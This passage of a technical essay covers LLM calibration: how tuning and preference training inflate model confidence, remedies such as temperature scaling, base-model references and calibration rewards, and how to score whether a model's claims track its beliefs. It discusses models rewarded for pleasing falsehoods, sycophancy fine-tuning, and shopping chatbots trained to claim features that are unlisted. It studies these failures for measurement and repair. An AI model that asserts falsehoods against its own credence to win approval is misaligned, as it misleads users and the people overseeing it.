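| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
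| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Calibration got worse at each step for all six models. On average, tuning added 13.1 percentage points to the calibration error, and the chat format added another 2.7. In each family, calibration worsened less in the larger model than in the smaller one. Gemma 3 4B had the largest error, 0.42, which is almost exactly the error of a model that always puts all its probability on one letter and is right 58% of the time.

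Exam questions are much like neutral queries, with no user to please and no incentive to answer falsely. The distortion therefore also occurs when there is no incentive to mislead. But comparing a base model with its tuned version can't show how much of the distortion comes from preference training, because developers also use instruction tuning and other reinforcement learning to produce the tuned version.

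### Stated confidence after tuning

Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence ChatGPT and GPT-4 stated was better calibrated than the alternatives. This suggested that if preference training mainly distorted token probabilities, researchers could avoid the distortion by asking the model how sure it was.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether asking avoids the problem. They put each of the four MMLU options to the model in turn and obtained its confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". These are the average calibration errors over the six models, with the letter probabilities from the previous test for comparison:

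| Measure | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Tuning made every measure worse. The chat format lowered the error of P(True) for three models and raised it for the other three.

The rows are harder to compare than the columns. For the three measures that involve asking, the model judged each option separately, and three out of four options were wrong. A model that said "90%" to everything would have an error of 0.65, and the error of the tuned models' percentages was close to that. Tian and colleagues asked only about the model's best guess, which is an easier test, and they didn't check how tuning had changed the models' stated confidence. Stated confidence could be the best measure for a tuned model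 and still be worse than it was before tuning.

Having the model judge every option is the more relevant test for a deception score, because the claim it makes to a rater may not be its best guess. If a tuned model gives high confidence to almost any claim, its falsehoods will look sincere.

Some newer models from OpenAI also state poorly calibrated confidence. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.33 for GPT-5-mini and 0.27 for GPT-5-nano on edited headlines that people had rated for humour. On ratings of how much control a text conveys, the errors were 0.62 and 0.45. Part of the error may come from people disagreeing on these judgments, but a well-calibrated model would state less confidence to allow for that.

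### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model the same question and answer twice, once with the answer in the assistant's turn and once with it in the user's turn. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, average confidence was higher by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. Calibration errors were higher by 10, 18 and 26 points.

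For stated percentages, the effect was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and less than 2 in Llama 3.1 70B. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, at 8 points for P(True), 11 for percentages and 22 for phrases. Mathematics problems, common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without listed options showed the effect too.

Only one of a question's four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. The models were overconfident in both cases, but more so when the answers appeared to be their own.

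Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, would produce the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is good. The earlier explanation for poor self-assessment, that a model finds its own mistakes plausible, doesn't explain this result, because the answers were identical in the two arrangements. But the prompts also differed slightly in wording, with one asking whether "your answer" was correct and the other whether "the answer" was, so the turn in which the answer appeared may not account for the whole difference.

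The bias matters for any test that questions a model right after it has misled someone. Suppose the model would give a false claim a P(True) of 0.30 if the user had made it. If the model made the claim itself, the average increase of 16 points would raise P(True) to 0.46 and lower the claim's insincerity score from 0.70 to 0.54. A researcher can reduce the bias by moving the claim into the user's turn before asking about it.

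### What developers publish about newer models

Developers now rarely publish before-and-after figures like those for GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call OpenAI's 2023 report a notable exception. Some figures for the newest models concern the related question of how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of a response such as "I don't know."

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. It reports that, on factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. In June 2026, the article *Behold Mythos!* reported a similar contrast for Claude Fable 5, which ranked first among the models tested in factual recall but 15th in avoiding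 wrong answers when it could have declined.

Neither result measures calibration. A model that answers whenever it is at least 30% sure will make more mistakes than one that answers only when it is at least 60% sure, even if both are perfectly calibrated. To tell a miscalibrated model from one that is just more willing to guess, we would need to know how confident the model was in each answer.

### Reward models that prefer confidence

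One proposed cause of the damage is that reward models favour answers that sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this on pairs of responses, one good and one bad, from a standard collection for evaluating reward models. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the responses, choosing high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. They then compared which response the reward model preferred in four conditions:

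- **No scores.** The reward models usually preferred the good response.
- **A good response against itself, with high and low scores.** They consistently preferred the copy with the high score.
- **A bad response against itself, with high and low scores.** They again preferred the copy with the high score.
- **A good response with a low score against a bad one with a high score.** They chose the bad response much more often than when neither had a score.

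The third condition is the clearest evidence of bias, because an accurate reward model would score a bad answer higher when its stated confidence is low. In the formula, a bias towards high confidence gives "Confidence: 9" a higher r(y) than "Confidence: 2" whether or not the answer is right, so training shifts probability towards the high number.

Leng and colleagues compared models answering commonsense questions before and after preference training, using RLHF for one pair of models and direct preference optimization (DPO) for the other. DPO trains the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In both pairs, the models' stated confidence was spread over the scale from 0 to 10 before preference training and was mostly near the top afterwards.

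The researchers also altered the suspected cause, the reward model. They retrained it to prefer high confidence after good responses and low confidence after bad ones, then used it for RLHF. The resulting models were better calibrated than those trained with the ordinary reward model. A control run with the same requests for confidence but the ordinary reward model did worse, so the improvement didn't come from the requests alone.

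This is good evidence that the reward model contributes to overconfidence, but it doesn't fully explain how. Leng and colleagues didn't add requests for a confidence score in the standard RLHF run, yet the model's stated confidence still became less well calibrated. A direct reward for high confidence scores can't easily explain that. A broader reward for sounding sure could, but the test with added scores didn't measure whether the reward model gives one.

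### Preference collapse

Preference training can also make a model overconfident when the reward model has no bias towards confident wording. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred answer in a pair more strongly than people do. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, collapse means that

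π(A) / [π(A) + π(B)] > the share of people who prefer A to B.

A weak penalty can turn a modest majority among raters into near certainty in the model. Reward models are usually fitted so that 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) matches the share of raters who prefer A to B, where g is A's reward minus B's. If 70% of raters prefer A, then g = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Suppose the starting model finds A and B equally likely. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the trained model chooses A over B 70% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.5 it chooses A 84% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9%.

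Xiao and colleagues argue that preference training also affects multiple-choice questions, leading the model to put most of its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is right. Three models trained with DPO had calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on a mixture of academic, medical and science questions, and 0.12 to 0.13 on a separate science exam.

Xiao and colleagues chose models that were poorly calibrated, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent in their tests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.167 for the tuned version of that model in the chat format, so whether the model seems well calibrated may depend on the questions and the prompt.

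The results fit preference collapse, but instruction tuning might also concentrate probability on one letter. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration, especially when the training examples were synthetic and poorly distributed. Adding RLHF afterwards made no significant difference, even after three passes through the data, so much of the harm attributed to preference training may come from the instruction tuning that precedes it.

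### Calibration over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of which kinds of training should preserve calibration. The theory applies to open-ended as well as multiple-choice questions because, like semantic entropy, it groups answers by meaning. The paper measures a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and taking the share that fall in the largest group. The model is calibrated if that share matches how often the most common answer is right.

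The argument resembles Kalai and colleagues' point that a miscalibrated base model could predict its training text better by rescaling some of its probabilities. If a model gives its most probable meaning 70% on questions where that meaning is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning would improve its predictions. This is the same operation as in the reward formula, called exponential tilting, but here the factor is chosen to improve prediction. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence, would improve its predictions.

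For the rest of the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds those adjustments that are easy to learn. To lower the probability of all the "Paris" answers, a model has to start adjusting at the first word, so before writing anything it has to estimate how likely it is to end up saying Paris, but not whether Paris is correct. They have only partial proofs for this part, so they rely more on experiments.

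The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. Supervised instruction tuning, in which a model learns to predict example answers, uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining and may preserve calibration. Reinforcement learning and DPO optimize other objectives, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards, but doesn't rule it out. Long reasoning should also harm calibration, because a model often can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

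Nakkiran and colleagues checked these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using two sets each of mathematics problems and factual questions, and models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a few words or a single sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many tuned models were overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and the one with only supervised tuning were better calibrated than the one that also had DPO.

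Most of the calibration loss in the Mistral result occurred during preference training, while the 2023 study found that most of it occurred during instruction tuning. Both could be right. Supervised tuning teaches a model to match its tuning data, so narrow or synthetic data can worsen its calibration on other questions, and later preference training may then add little further loss. One family of models isn't enough to establish which pattern is more common.

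Tuning can also make answers depend more on how a question is phrased. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that paraphrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's RLHF version more than those of its base version. Relying on a single wording of a neutral query is therefore risky with a tuned model, which may give one answer with high confidence and then a different answer with equal confidence when the wording changes.

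The prediction about reasoning held on the mathematics problems. When base models reasoned step by step, they became underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples. Tuned models were also underconfident on those problems, but overconfident on harder ones. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict a model's own final answers from the question alone. Calibration was better when the add-ons could do this well, as the theory predicts.

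To be fair, a neutral query should allow the model as much reasoning as it had when it answered the rater, but reasoning can make the share of sampled answers that agree a poor estimate of confidence. Suppose the model reasons before each sampled answer, and gives the true answer in 55% of samples and the falsehood it told the rater in 15%. The margin of 0.40 suggests moderate insincerity. But if the most common answer to such questions is almost always right, the model had much better information than the margin indicates.

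### Overconfidence from checkable rewards

Overconfidence can also arise when no human preferences are involved. Developers now train many models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. A correct result typically gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, so sounding confident or pleasing a rater doesn't increase the reward.

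Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked Qwen3-8B through this kind of training and tested it on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Its overconfidence error, a version of ECE that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the training improved the model's reasoning.

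The model was therefore badly overconfident before this training, and the training made it somewhat more overconfident. The smaller variance may matter more for grading deception, because it makes it hard to tell a firm belief from a weak one.

Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward used in training. Expected reward is the total probability the model gives to correct responses, so there is no incentive to keep any probability on alternatives. Without a term that encourages variety, every optimal solution gives wrong answers a probability of zero, and putting all the probability on one correct response is optimal. Ma and colleagues argue that every optimal solution concentrates on one response in this way, but that is too strong, because a model that divided all its probability among several correct responses would earn the same reward.

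Such certainty would be justified on the training problems, because the model would always be right. But Ma and colleagues argue that on new problems, a model's very concentrated probabilities will stay concentrated when the question changes slightly, even if the change makes its answer wrong. In the reward formula, training without a penalty corresponds to letting β approach zero, where even a small difference in reward leads to certainty.

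*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 or 0 also encourages a model to guess when it is unsure, as do the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticized.

This training never rewards false answers, so a model's high confidence in a falsehood isn't evidence that it learned to mislead people. But inflated confidence in true answers can make a later mistake look like a blatant lie.

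## Ways to restore calibration and their limits

Researchers have tried to repair distorted confidence by adjusting a trained model's probabilities and by changing what training rewards. Most of these methods reduce calibration error considerably. But a deception score specifically requires b to be low when the model makes a claim against its own better information.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair divides the model's raw score for each answer by a constant before turning the scores into probabilities. If answer i has score zᵢ, its probability becomes

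pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the same temperature that users set for sampling. Applying it raises each original probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a value above 1 flattens the probabilities. Researchers usually choose the T that minimizes the average negative logarithm of the right answer's probability on a set of questions with known answers.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried temperature scaling on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's calibration looked very poor, but a single temperature of T = 2.5 largely fixed it on three sets of questions. They warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

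Temperature scaling works well when training has only sharpened the model's probabilities. Suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training raises both to the power 2.5 and rescales them to 0.73 and 0.27. Setting the temperature T to 2.5 recovers 0.6 and 0.4 exactly. Under the reward formula from the previous section, training sharpens probabilities in this way when an answer's reward rises linearly with the logarithm of its original probability, so that training favours answers that were already likely.

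A reward that reverses the order of two answers does damage of a different kind. In the earlier example, the base model gave the truth 0.9 and a pleasing falsehood 0.1, and training changed these to 0.14 and 0.86. With T = 2.5, each probability is raised to the power 0.4:

- falsehood: 0.86^0.4 ≈ 0.94
- truth: 0.14^0.4 ≈ 0.46
- falsehood after rescaling: 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.46) ≈ 0.67

The insincerity score for the falsehood rises from 0.14 to 0.33, but it would have been 0.90 using the base model's credence. Raising the temperature moves the model's confidence in the falsehood closer to 0.5 but never below it, so the margin r − b stays negative and the assertion never meets Marsili's condition. If such reversals are rare, the model's overall calibration can still look excellent.

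Matrix scaling, which Sahoo (2026) applies in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, is more flexible. It multiplies the logarithms of the option probabilities by a matrix and adds a constant for each option, so it can change which option is most probable. In Sahoo's tests it raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 percentage points and reduced calibration error. Because it applies the same matrix to every question, it can correct a general bias, such as favouring the letter A, but it can't identify the particular questions on which a reward reversed the answers.

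Xiao and colleagues go beyond rescaling and fine-tune the model again after preference training, using questions from the subject where they want good calibration. Up to a point, this restores calibration without hurting performance. Training further for accuracy makes calibration worse again, so they then add a penalty on calibration error.

### The base model as a reference

Questions with known answers are often scarce, but the base model is usually well calibrated and can serve as a reference without them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities for the answer options as close as possible to the base model's.

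Fitting the temperature to the base model's probabilities on every question makes the tuned model underconfident. When the two models choose different options, the base model's probabilities reflect how likely its own choice is to be correct, and the tuned model's choice is typically more accurate. Luo and colleagues prove that if the base model assigns the tuned model's choice a probability below chance (1/k for k options), the best temperature for that question is infinite. They therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option.

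On MMLU, the method cut the calibration error of the tuned Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperature scaling with a small set of labelled questions reduced it to 0.097. The reference model doesn't have to be the tuned model's own base. Luo and colleagues used Gemma's base model to reduce GPT-4o's calibration error on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

The excluded questions, where the two models disagree, matter most for detecting deception. In the two-answer example, the base model gave the falsehood 0.1, well below the chance level of 0.5, so the best fit would flatten the tuned model's probabilities to 50/50. Excluding the question is sensible if the aim is good calibration on average, but the disagreement is a reason to look closer when trying to find answers that a reward has reversed.

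A more direct approach is to have the base model score the tuned model's answer. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the question and answer into the base model and takes the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens. This works for free-text answers as well as lettered options. Across five datasets and three model families, it reduced calibration error by an average of 42.9% compared with the best alternatives that use no labels. A version that needs less computation, which learns to map the tuned model's internal activity to the base model's, reduced it by 35.3%.

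The gains were uneven. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.031 on trivia, but only from 0.453 to 0.246 on questions from real Google searches. Temperature scaling with labelled data reduced the error on the Google questions to 0.046.

This approach works on the reversed answer, where temperature scaling fails. The base model was never trained on the reward, so it still gives the falsehood 0.1, and the insincerity score is 0.90. But averaging over tokens can hide the difference between a true answer and a false one. Suppose the tuned model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the base model gives each of the first five words 0.98 and "Sydney" 0.10. The average is 0.83. The same sentence with "Canberra" at 0.90 averages 0.97, so the margin is about 0.13 instead of 0.80. It is better to compare only the words that differ between the two answers.

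A base model predicts how a text will continue, so its probabilities also depend on the context. If the text is a sales pitch, the model may well assign high probability to exaggerated claims. Researchers should therefore take the base model's probabilities from a neutral query, not from the conversation in which the tuned model made its claim.

Even then, the result is the base model's credence. Tuning can add knowledge or change what a model believes, so a sincere answer from the tuned model can look insincere when compared with the base model's credence. A large gap between the two models is good evidence that training changed the answer, but weaker evidence that the tuned model still knows its answer is wrong.

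The method may also fail on models trained to reason at length. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) report that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated in their tests. They instead sample two answers from the model to each of many questions and record whether the answers match. They then fit a rising step function that maps an existing confidence score to the rate of agreement. If answers with a score of 0.95 match a second answer 70% of the time, the function maps 0.95 to 0.70.

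For grading deception, agreement among a model's answers has an advantage over accuracy as a calibration target because it depends on what the model tends to say, not whether the answer is true. A settled misconception keeps its high confidence, as it should in a measure of belief. But a model that gives the same falsehood every time under pressure also produces high agreement, so this method, too, should be used with the neutral query.

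### Correcting the reward model's taste for confidence

The other remedies change the training. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to favour high confidence only after good responses. On grade-school mathematics, using this reward model lowered Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary RLHF and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the confidence statement from a response, obtains the reward R for what remains, and compares R with a running average R̄ of recent rewards. If the model stated confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

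R′ = R + 2(R − R̄)(s − 0.5).

High confidence now earns a bonus on responses that score above average and a penalty on those that score below it.

Neither method uses known correct answers. A response counts as good if people preferred it or the reward model scored it highly, which is a serious problem when the reward model scores a falsehood above the truth. Suppose the average reward is 0, a pleasing falsehood scores 1 and the truth scores −1. If the model states a confidence of 0.9 in each, the adjusted rewards are 1.8 and −1.8, and the falsehood's advantage grows from 2 points to 3.6. The model learns to state high confidence when raters will like its answer. This improves calibration if raters mostly approve correct answers, but where they approve falsehoods, the added confidence makes those falsehoods look sincere.

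### Rewards based on proper scoring rules

Where a program can check the answers, developers can reward accurate confidence directly. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The algebra used earlier for a hearer's expected error gives an expected Brier score of

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the model gets the lowest expected score by stating q = p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

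Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the rule in a method called RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (q − z)².

If the model states q = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of success.

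Without the first term, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which is highest at both p = 0 and p = 1. Damani and colleagues warn that a model trained only for calibration may learn to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. A logarithmic penalty has the same weakness even when a point for correctness is added. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − ln 2 ≈ −0.19 on average, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0.

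Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then also tested it on six other datasets:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
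| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model trained to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question it was trained on, reducing it to 0.03 with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's error was still large, at 0.21. Deception tests will often use questions unlike those in training, so the error there is likely to be closer to 0.21 than to 0.03.

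### Preparing a model to state low confidence

Reinforcement learning adjusts only the behaviour a model already shows in training, and most models hardly ever state low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems. They prove that the training update towards or away from each confidence value is proportional to how often the model writes it, so the probability of a rare value such as 0.3 changes very slowly, even when that value would earn a better reward.

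If a model never states a confidence below 0.8, its expected Brier score (where lower is better) on an answer with a 30% chance of being right is at least 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5² = 0.46. That is more than double the 0.21 it would get by stating 0.3. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning:

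1. The model answers each question 50 times, and a program marks the answers.
2. Each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and its own mark. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 0.4, so right answers get 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2.
3. The researchers draw equal numbers of answers for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
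4. The model learns to state the target confidence after every answer, but learns the reasoning only from right answers.

Adding CalibSFT before RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on mathematics and from 0.694 to 0.713 on other subjects. CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC on the other subjects from 0.657 to 0.612, so it works best as preparation for RLCR.

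A wider spread of confidence values is useful for a graded deception score. But the training targets depend on whether the model's answers are marked correct, as well as on the model's state. If the model has a settled misconception, all 50 answers are wrong and the target is 0. Training then teaches the model to state zero confidence in something it consistently takes to be true. The model may come to doubt the claim, or it may only learn what number to write after that kind of answer. In the second case, its stated confidence is better calibrated but reports its belief less accurately.

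### Teaching a model when not to answer

Another approach starts from the decision to answer at all. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling a model how costly mistakes are. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With probability p of being right, answering earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p > t. At t = 0.75, for example, a mistake costs 3 points and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

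In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on this rule with a random t for each question, but the model's refusals barely depended on t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers aren't penalized. The method worked better when the model answered every question and stated a confidence q, and a program withheld the answer if q was below t. Averaging a rescaled version of the reward over all values of t gives 2qz − q², which equals z − (q − z)², the same reward as in RLCR.

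The model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on mathematics. On a hard competition set, withholding its low-confidence answers raised the logarithm of its ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. On factual questions, which it wasn't trained on, its calibration error was about the same as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer correctly. Calibration therefore seems to be partly separate from knowledge.

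This training could make deception easier to identify. If a model reliably withholds answers it is unsure of, fewer of its false statements will be guesses. The rest will be either firmly held misconceptions or claims it had reason to reject, and neutral queries can distinguish between these two fairly well.

Wu and colleagues also obtained good confidence estimates from the critic, a network that predicts the reward during reinforcement learning. The critic's estimate doesn't depend on what the model writes about its confidence. But the critic estimates whatever the training rewards, which in preference training would be approval.

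### Confidence in a claim the model knows to be false

All the methods that reward correctness train a model to predict whether an answer will be marked right, on questions that give it no incentive to mislead. The answer it assesses is nearly always its best attempt, so low confidence in training indicates that the attempt may be wrong. The model is almost never trained to assess a claim it made while favouring a different one.

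Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to Canberra being Australia's capital and 0.03 to Sydney, but tells a rater "Sydney". If training taught it to assess the specific claim it just made, it will report a confidence of about 0.03 and reveal the lie. If training taught it to report how often it gets geography questions right, it will report about 0.95. The two habits are rewarded almost equally in training whenever the model gives its best answer, so we can't tell from good calibration on sincere answers which one it learned.

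Some results suggest that the training teaches a model more than its success rates. After RLCR, a model's confidence in contradictory answers to the same question added up to about 1 on the training task, as it should. On other datasets the total exceeded 1, but by less than after ordinary reinforcement learning. CalibSFT also gives right and wrong answers to the same question different targets, which encourages the model to assess the answer as well as the question.

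*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of a model trained with the same reward as RLCR. The model's calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and the share of its wrong answers given with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Its internal activity changed little overall. Before training, both right and wrong answers led to high stated confidence in the last layers of the network, but after training many wrong answers led to low stated confidence. Guo and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already had a weak internal signal of confidence and that training made its stated confidence follow that signal more closely.

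If they are right, calibration training makes stated confidence reflect something in the model more accurately, as a measure of belief must. But the signal separated right answers from wrong ones when the answers were sincere, and a deliberate falsehood might not produce the same signal. Overstating its confidence could also help a model mislead someone, and later preference training could well reward that and undo the improvement.

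A calibration-trained model is therefore safest to use with the neutral query, which resembles its training. In that setting, the training could correct the overconfidence that makes a near-guess look like a flagrant lie, without relying on an honest report from the model about a falsehood it has just told.

That use assumes that rewarding falsehoods elsewhere does not damage answers to neutral questions. Sahoo tested something close to this by training Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers. The model gained 1 point for agreeing and lost 1 for contradicting, and could gain up to half a point more for confident language. On 1,000 ordinary MMLU questions, calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The result is mildly reassuring, but the training was short, and at the outset the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three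 sampled prompts.

Sahoo also reports that after matrix scaling, the model had more calibration error than a control trained on correct trivia answers (0.042 against 0.037), and interprets this as lasting damage from the reward. This is weak evidence, because the model with no extra training did worse than both, at 0.060. Sahoo also measured confidence on ordinary exam questions, not on the planted wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether the model's confidence revealed its falsehoods.

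## The Bullshit Index: measuring whether claims follow beliefs

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants that had learned to please customers. They compared what each model believed about a product with what it told the customer about it.

The Bullshit Index is meant to measure bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Liars keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas bullshitters intend "neither to report the truth nor to conceal it", according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*.

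### Correlating beliefs with claims

The index needs two numbers for each statement. One is the model's belief p, the probability it gives to the statement being true. The other is its claim y, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The index is

1 − |r|,

where r is the point-biserial correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the two variables can only be 0 or 1:

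r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model asserts, μ₀ is the average belief in those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it asserts. (This r is unrelated to the r that stands for the best rival's credence.)

If r is close to +1, the model asserts what it believes and denies what it doesn't. If r is close to −1, it does the reverse, which is systematic lying. Both give an index near 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on belief as closely as an honest speaker's do. If r is near 0, the model's beliefs barely predict its claims, and the index is close to 1.

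Suppose four speakers share the same beliefs about whether six televisions have a certain feature. The columns show their belief for each television, and the cells show what they tell a customer:

| Speaker | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Liar | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | −0.96 | 0.04 |
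| Indifferent | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Overclaimer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.58 | 0.42 |

For the overclaimer, μ₁ is 0.58, μ₀ is 0.10, σ is 0.311 and q is 5/6, so r = (0.48 / 0.311) × 0.373 ≈ 0.58.

The index doesn't depend on whether the televisions have the feature. A model that sincerely reports false beliefs gets a low index, so honest errors don't count as bullshit. But an index of 1 doesn't prove indifference. The third speaker may have ignored her beliefs, or she may have told the truth about three televisions and deliberately lied about the other three.

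### The shopping assistants

The models came from an earlier experiment, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *RLHS*. A chatbot has a list of eight features for each of three products, while the customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about the rest. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It compared conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose the more satisfying one before learning whether the product met the customer's needs. Preference training then used 10,000 of these comparisons. No people took part in the training, but in each of ten scenarios used as a check, most human participants preferred the same chatbot as the simulated customer.

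For *Machine Bullshit*, the researchers took 1,200 shopping scenarios and picked out the cheapest product in each. They then made three versions of every scenario by changing what the chatbot's list said about the feature the customer wanted:

- **Positive:** the product has the feature.
- **Negative:** the product lacks it.
- **Unknown:** the list doesn't specify.

To measure belief, they asked the model whether the product had the feature, with "1) Yes" and "2) No" as the only options, and used the probability of the first token of its answer. To identify the claim, a language model read the chatbot's reply and decided whether it said that the product had the feature, lacked it, or might have either. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over five runs:

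| Chatbot's information | Said present, before → after | Said uncertain, before → after | Said absent, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unknown | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
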